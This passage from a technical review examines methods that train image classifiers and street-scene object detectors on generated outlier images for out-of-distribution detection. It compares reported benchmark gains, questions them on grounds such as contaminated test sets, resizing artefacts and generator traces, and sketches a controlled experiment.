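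If the printed values are right, these outliers are ordinary prompted images, and many should show the known class named in the prompt. Training on them still reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 63.06% to 40.85%. The DREAM-OOD experiments lacked a control that used plain generated pictures of the known classes as outliers, and this result comes close to providing one. It suggests that some of the benefit of generated outliers does not come from unfamiliar content. FodFoM puts its outliers in an extra class, so the network can separate generated hens from photographed ones by traces of the generator. That may be why it avoids the failure seen in BOOD, where outliers generated from unmoved embeddings ruined a detector trained with the energy loss.

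FodFoM's other outliers need no image generator. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects by name, draws a box around the known object, and FodFoM blurs everything inside it. It skips photographs in which the object fills half the picture or more. The only word needed is the class name, to find the object, and the photograph supplies everything else. The figures below are average FPR95, without the additional contrastive loss that FodFoM normally uses:

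| Outliers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.06 | 44.06 |
| Generated from captions | 40.85 | 36.32 |
| Blurred photographs | 53.32 | 35.49 |
| Both | 35.31 | 35.00 |

On ImageNet-100, blurring alone achieves 95% of the combined improvement, so any method that edits photographs with a diffusion model should include blurred photographs as a baseline.

On DREAM-OOD's version of ImageNet-100, the full FodFoM has an FPR95 of 37.75%, compared with 38.76% for DREAM-OOD. FodFoM uses fewer generated images (78,000 instead of 100,000), but it also uses a stronger test-time score, ReAct, which has an FPR95 of 40.72% without any outliers.

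### SynOE-OD: unusual objects in street scenes

Unlike a classifier, an object detector for a car may miss an unknown object entirely, because its training treats everything outside the known classes as background. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) address this with a method called SynOE-OD. They paint unusual objects into street photographs and train the detector to find them as one extra class.

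The words came from ChatGPT, which listed 90 objects that would be unusual in a street scene, including animals and household items. Stable Diffusion paints one of them over a known object, such as a car, or onto an empty stretch of road. The photograph determines the street, the viewpoint and the object's position and approximate size, so the words specify only the kind of object.

Some edits fail, and Grounding DINO catches them. If the prompt was for a penguin in place of a car, it receives both names and reports which one fits. If it finds a penguin, it draws a tight box around it. If the generator has painted another car, SynOE-OD restores the original photograph, and if there is no object at all, it discards the box. This deals with the failed outliers that harm training most. Restoring 1,307 repainted cars raised the detector's average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. (Average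 precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how few false detections it makes, and higher is better.)

Ilyas and colleagues compared SynOE-OD with VOS on photographs containing 557 road obstacles:

| Training | Obstacles found | False detections | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outliers | 142 | 144 | 11.3 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 1.4 |
| SynOE-OD | 474 | 471 | 47.6 |

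Training on images can teach a detector both to locate objects it would otherwise ignore and to classify them, whereas training on feature vectors can only teach it to classify objects it has already located. However, training on images reduces average precision on the known classes by about two points, and half of SynOE-OD's detections in this test are still false.

On the three test sets of OoDIS, a benchmark for unknown objects in street scenes, one version of SynOE-OD reached average precisions of 55.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%. The best earlier method, which searches for obstacles by name without training on outliers, reached 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%. SynOE-OD's results are much more encouraging than those of Dream-Box, whose outliers, specified by text prompts, made a detector perform worse than the plain energy score. The reason for the contrast isn't clear, because SynOE-OD and Dream-Box differ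 in their training, outliers and test images.

Twenty of ChatGPT's 90 objects also appear in the test photographs, which could have given SynOE-OD an unfair advantage. Ilyas and colleagues retrained once without those 20 and once without 20 others that don't appear in the tests. For one detector, average precision on the road obstacles fell from 48.7% to 47.2% without the test objects and to 48.3% without the others. For another, on a different set of street obstacles, it fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the test objects and to 25.1% without the others, so removing the others did slightly more harm. Evidently the list didn't have to include the objects in the test photographs.

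## How far the reported gains can be trusted

Most of the evidence that generated outliers help image classifiers consists of average scores on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100. These averages can improve because the classifier has learned to recognise unfamiliar things, but also because the baselines were weak, the test images were flawed, or the outliers carried information unrelated to their content.

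### A small lead over ReAct

ReAct's AUROC on ImageNet-100 is 0.38 points below DREAM-OOD's. Du and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.4 for DREAM-OOD over three training runs, so this gap is no larger than the usual variation between runs. The gap in FPR95 is 2.4 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.2, so DREAM-OOD probably does better at the 95% threshold on these four test sets.

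Three runs measure only the variation caused by randomness in training. The result could vary far more with a different hundred classes or different OOD images, since ReAct's FPR95 ranges from 22.4% on iNaturalist to 59.3% on Textures. GOOD leads ReAct by much more, but much of that lead comes from a score that uses statistics of the whole test set.

### One protocol for synthetic and real outliers

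*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 detection methods on shared benchmarks. One benchmark has 200 known ImageNet classes, with SSB-hard and NINCO as the near-OOD sets, as in the SONA experiments. Its far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. Outlier exposure trains on real photographs of the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes. Zhang and colleagues used separate classes for training outliers, tuning and testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers belonged to the test classes, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

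The comparison has no methods that generate images. However, Yoon and colleagues give exactly the same figures for the energy score and outlier exposure, so their results for DREAM-OOD and SONA presumably belong to the same benchmark:

| Method | Outliers | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest softmax probability | None | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Energy | None | 82.50 | 90.86 |
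| ReAct | None | 81.87 | 92.31 |
| k-NN distance | None | 81.57 | 93.16 |
| ASH | None | 82.38 | 93.90 |
| VOS | Feature vectors | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| NPOS | Feature vectors | 79.40 | 94.49 |
| Outlier exposure | Real photographs | 84.84 | 89.02 |
| DREAM-OOD | Generated images | 80.62 | 92.29 |
| SONA | Edited photographs | 88.38 | 95.87 |

VOS again barely differs from the energy score. DREAM-OOD ties with ReAct on far-OOD inputs but is worse on near-OOD inputs than every post hoc score in the table. NPOS does even worse on near-OOD inputs. SONA is the best on both kinds of input. This is the most encouraging result here for synthetic outliers, although it comes from SONA's own designers.

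Zhang and colleagues conclude that real outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure has a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, compared with 80.91% for the energy score. But it trains on small ImageNet photographs as outliers, and one of the two near-OOD test sets also consists of small ImageNet photographs, from different classes. On far-OOD inputs, outlier exposure reaches 81.41%, below the k-NN score's 82.40%.

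Detectors that score higher on easy tests tend to score higher on hard ones too. Mukhoti and colleagues found this with the near-OOD images they generated for testing, and Zhang and colleagues found it among methods on ImageNet-1K. The table shows that this pattern can fail with outlier training, so a far-OOD average can't replace a near-OOD test. This matters if near-OOD inputs are more likely to cause serious failures, as *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* argues.

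The definition of "near" in this benchmark is slightly circular. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors to identify, not by measuring similarity.

Most papers on synthetic outliers also omit a comparison with AugMix, a baseline that takes little compute and trains on randomly distorted and blended versions of each ID image with its usual label. AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.17% to 82.16% and the classifier's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

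### Known classes among the test images

An OOD test set should contain no known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by examining 400 random images from each of a dozen sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K. The right-hand column below, calculated here from their counts, gives the FPR95 of a perfect detector, one that rejects every truly OOD image and accepts 95% of the images containing a known class.

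| OOD set | Images containing a known class | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% |

Sometimes a whole category in the outlier test set overlaps with a known class. Places includes hayfields, lagoons and underwater scenes, while ImageNet-1K has classes for hay, lakeshores and coral reefs. In other cases, a picture of an unknown class also contains a known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the usual evaluation counts as a mistake. It counts a weaker network's low-confidence prediction of "squirrel monkey" as a success.

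With all thousand ImageNet classes known, SynOOD reports a low FPR95 of 12.1% on Places, which means it accepts 121 of every 1,000 Places images as known. But about 595 of every 1,000 contain a known class, so SynOOD must reject at least 474 of those 595. Whether it is right to reject them depends on definitions, such as whether a lagoon counts as a lakeshore and whether an object in the background counts at all. A lower FPR95 on Places therefore isn't clearly better.

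The problem is smaller when fewer classes are known. A detector for ImageNet-100 should reject an image of a coral reef unless coral reefs are one of its hundred classes. About 6% of the Places images would show one of the hundred classes if the known objects in Places were spread evenly over all thousand. The spread is probably uneven, because a few classes, such as seashores and lakeshores, account for many of those objects, so the true figure depends heavily on which hundred classes were drawn at random. The same reasoning applies to SSB-hard in the 200-class table above.

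Contamination also makes methods harder to rank. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known classes from their Places sample, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score but only 19.6 with the softmax score, so the contaminated sample had hidden some of the difference between the two scores.

NINCO, their replacement set, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image. On NINCO, many detectors struggled to improve consistently on the largest softmax probability, which fits the near-OOD column of the OpenOOD table. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. It is also harder than the older sets. Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 using the softmax score wrongly accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD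 images, compared with 70.3% for iNaturalist and 66.2% for Textures.

### Traces of resizing

The CIFAR test bed has a different flaw. Researchers have to shrink most OOD photographs to CIFAR's image size, and the crudest method, copying the nearest pixel, makes them grainy.

*CSI* (2020) tests how much this gives away, using a score that knows nothing about objects. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

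$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \lVert x^{(i)} - x^{(j)} \rVert^2,$$

and measures how far the total is from the average for the training images. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 contributes 0.02, while 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 contributes 0.34. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this score alone had an AUROC of 95.70% on the widely used resized version of LSUN. On a version made with a better resizing method, it had 44.13%, slightly below chance.

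The resizing method affects real detectors too. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) took 10,000 LSUN images and shrank them in several ways. A CIFAR-100 classifier using the energy score accepted 52.4% of the images after a crude method and 84.9% of the same images after bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels. The 32.5-point difference is about five times DREAM-OOD's lead over NPOS on CIFAR-100.

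*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) corrects one test in stages, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. These are the energy score's results:

| Version of the OOD set | FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| Original test images, crude resizing | 1.56 |
| Validation images, crude resizing | 22.8 |
| Validation images, bilinear resizing | 45.6 |
| Known classes moved to the ID data | 50.6 |

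FPR95 rose from about 1% to about 50%. Resizing accounts for a little under half of the increase and the known classes for about a tenth. The rest came from switching to another part of the same dataset, which the paper doesn't explain.

This makes it hard to treat DREAM-OOD's 1.1% on iSUN, or GOOD's 0.07%, as evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise unfamiliar scenes. The resizing experiments cover only LSUN and ImageNet images, so the explanation is an inference for iSUN. It also depends on training with shrunken outliers, which could have taught the classifier to detect traces of resizing. Without that training, any such traces aren't enough for a classifier to reject most of the images, since the plain energy score accepts 73.6% of iSUN.

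Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized LSUN set from their benchmark because of its artefacts, but others still use resized images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), for example, tests on LSUN and iSUN at 32 by 32 pixels.

### What the generator already knows

DREAM-OOD needs Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion captioned images, although Du and colleagues describe the method as needing only the ID data and its class names. ImageNet-100, by comparison, has around 130,000 training images. Those 5 billion images almost certainly include plants, scenes and textures like those in the test sets, so the generated outliers can contain some of what Stable Diffusion learned from them.

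Li and colleagues measured a similar effect when they tested 54 classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Some of the best classifiers had trained on ImageNet-21K before learning the thousand known classes. Their AUROC was much higher than their accuracy on the known classes would suggest, presumably because they had already trained on images like the outliers. A generator trained on images of the test classes could give a classifier a similar advantage, though less directly.

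ReAct does not use the 5 billion images used to train DREAM-OOD's image generator, so comparing the two methods partly compares different amounts of data. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working detector, since the generator is freely available. DREAM-OOD's gain may also shrink for a class that is new to both the generator and the classifier, such as a new kind of manufacturing defect.

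Retraining the generator without any data resembling the test classes would show whether the gains depend on its having seen such data, but this would take a lot of compute. Using test classes that didn't exist when the generator was trained would be easier. It would also help to compare generated outliers with real ones selected from the captioned collection used to train the generator. If the real ones worked as well, the gains would come from what the generator learned about the visual world rather than from an ability to create new things.

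### Telling generated images from real ones

In DREAM-OOD's outlier loss, every in-distribution example is a photograph and every outlier is a generated image. A classifier could therefore minimise the loss by detecting faint patterns that the generator leaves, without using the content of the images.

Learning to recognise generated images by their texture wouldn't, on its own, improve the reported results. The test images are all real, so a detector that relied only on this shortcut would treat known and unknown classes alike and have an AUROC of 50%. The exception is a test set that shares a trace with the outliers, as shrunken images may do on CIFAR-100. Otherwise, the shortcut is more likely to waste the outliers, because a classifier that can separate the two groups by texture doesn't need to learn much about hens and guinea fowl. DREAM-OOD's results on full-sized photographs might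 therefore understate the value of its outliers.

Earlier results are mixed on whether the classifier responds to an image's content or to traces left by the image generator. BOOD's failure with unmoved embeddings suggests that it responds to content, but FodFoM's success with captioned images suggests that it can rely on traces.

The missing control is to generate images of the known classes with the same generator, process them in the same way and label them as ID. The classifier then can't identify outliers by signs that an image was generated, and has to use the content. DREAM-ID already produces suitable images. If detection stays the same or improves with the control, the gain comes from the outliers' content. If the gain disappears, the classifier was relying on traces left by the generator. Someone would have to check a sample of the generated ID images first, because a malformed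 hen labelled as ID would train the classifier to accept abnormal birds as ID.

A quicker check, which needs no retraining, is to run an existing detector on generated pictures of known classes and count how many it rejects. If it rejects 5% of real hens and 80% of convincing generated ones, it has learned to detect generated images.

### The cost on shifted images

Outlier training can improve detection but make the classifier less accurate on known classes whose appearance has shifted. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on such images by more than 10%. The outliers were the small ImageNet photographs from the OpenOOD benchmark. The shifted images were CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, and pictures of the same kinds of object from the STL-10 and CINIC-10 datasets.

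The usual accuracy figures would not reveal a problem with blurred images. Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images only from 95.06% to 94.63%. DREAM-OOD's accuracy loss of a tenth of a point on ImageNet-100 is therefore little reassurance about how its classifier handles a blurred photo of a hen.

The simplest reply from defenders of outlier exposure is to use two networks, a plain classifier to name the object and an outlier-trained one to decide whether to trust the name. Outlier training then doesn't affect the predicted labels, though this takes more computation. The second network can still flag blurred photos of hens as outliers, but detectors without outlier training do that too. When Zhang and colleagues added shifted images of known classes to the ID test data on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score fell from 76.02%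 to 60.79%.

The experiment's results may also not generalise far, because it used one small network, one dataset and one set of outliers, and each training batch contained twice as many outliers as in-distribution images. The outliers came from ImageNet, as did the STL-10 images and many of the CINIC-10 images. The network may therefore have learned to assign low confidence to anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, including known objects. This can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it suggests that some of the damage came from the choice of outliers rather than from outlier exposure in general.

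Another reply concerns the main argument of Li and colleagues, that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The logistic loss used by DREAM-OOD comes close to doing this. With equal numbers of ID images and outliers, a sufficiently flexible network minimises it by giving

$$p_{\text{ID}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

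where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of the ID data and the training outliers. An input that is three times as likely under the ID data as under the outliers gets 75%. So training with outliers does ask the right question, but only about the outliers it was given. The "other" class that Li and colleagues tried had the same limitation. For generated outliers, everything then depends on whether $p_{\text{out}}$ covers the inputs that the detector will meet.

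On balance, the replies make outlier exposure defensible where a false alarm does little harm and a person can check the flagged image. They are less convincing for a system that has to keep working in fog. Either way, papers on synthetic outliers should report accuracy on shifted images of known classes, which takes little extra work.

### An experiment on nearness and prompts

A fair test of DREAM-OOD's claim has to separate the effect of how an outlier is specified from the effect of how close the resulting image is to the training data. Existing comparisons change both at once, and less effort tends to go into their prompts than into their embeddings.

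The experiment could start with two pools of images from the same current generator, say 200,000 images each. One pool would come from embeddings sampled at the edge of the training data, and the other from prompts written by a language model given the list of known classes and some training photographs. Both methods should get the same number of tuning attempts, using validation classes that appear in neither the prompts nor the test. The language model should also get feedback on which of its images landed near the training data and a chance to try again, since the embedding method has that information from the start.

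People would then check a random sample from each pool for known classes. A plain classifier trained only on ID images would provide the features for measuring each image's k-NN distance, and repeating the ranking with a second, unrelated network would test whether it depends on the feature space. Sorting each of the two pools by distance into near, middle and far outliers gives six groups. Each group should supply the same number of training images, with similar variety, because a difference in variety could otherwise look like an effect of distance. The final classifiers would use the same architecture, loss and image processing, and all would train with generated ID images labelled as ID.

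| Comparison | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Near and far outliers from the same pool | The value of nearness |
| Prompted and sampled outliers at the same distance | Any advantage of one source apart from distance |
| Share of each pool that is both near and truly OOD | How well each method specifies near outliers |
| Training with and without the generated ID images | The effect of the generator's traces |

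The most direct test of the argument against text prompts is to compare how often sampled and prompted images are usable near outliers, meaning close to the training distribution but outside it. If 20% of the sampled images and 1% of the prompted ones qualified, prompting would be an inefficient way to get them, even if the few successes worked just as well in training. If the shares were similar, the argument would have little support.

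The baselines should include ReAct and ASH, AugMix, blurred training photographs, and real outliers mined at the same three distances. Real outliers are needed because RODEO's advantage over plain ImageNet images nearly vanished on CIFAR-10. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD would supply human-checked unknown classes for testing, though the experimenters would need to report results separately for any class named in the prompts. Corrupted and redrawn images of the known classes would show how much the synthetic outliers harm performance under shift.

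Reliably detecting a half-point difference in AUROC takes about ten runs per group if AUROC varies between runs as much as DREAM-OOD's does, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If each final classifier takes 8.5 hours to train, as DREAM-OOD's does, the six groups would need about 510 hours of training, excluding the baselines.
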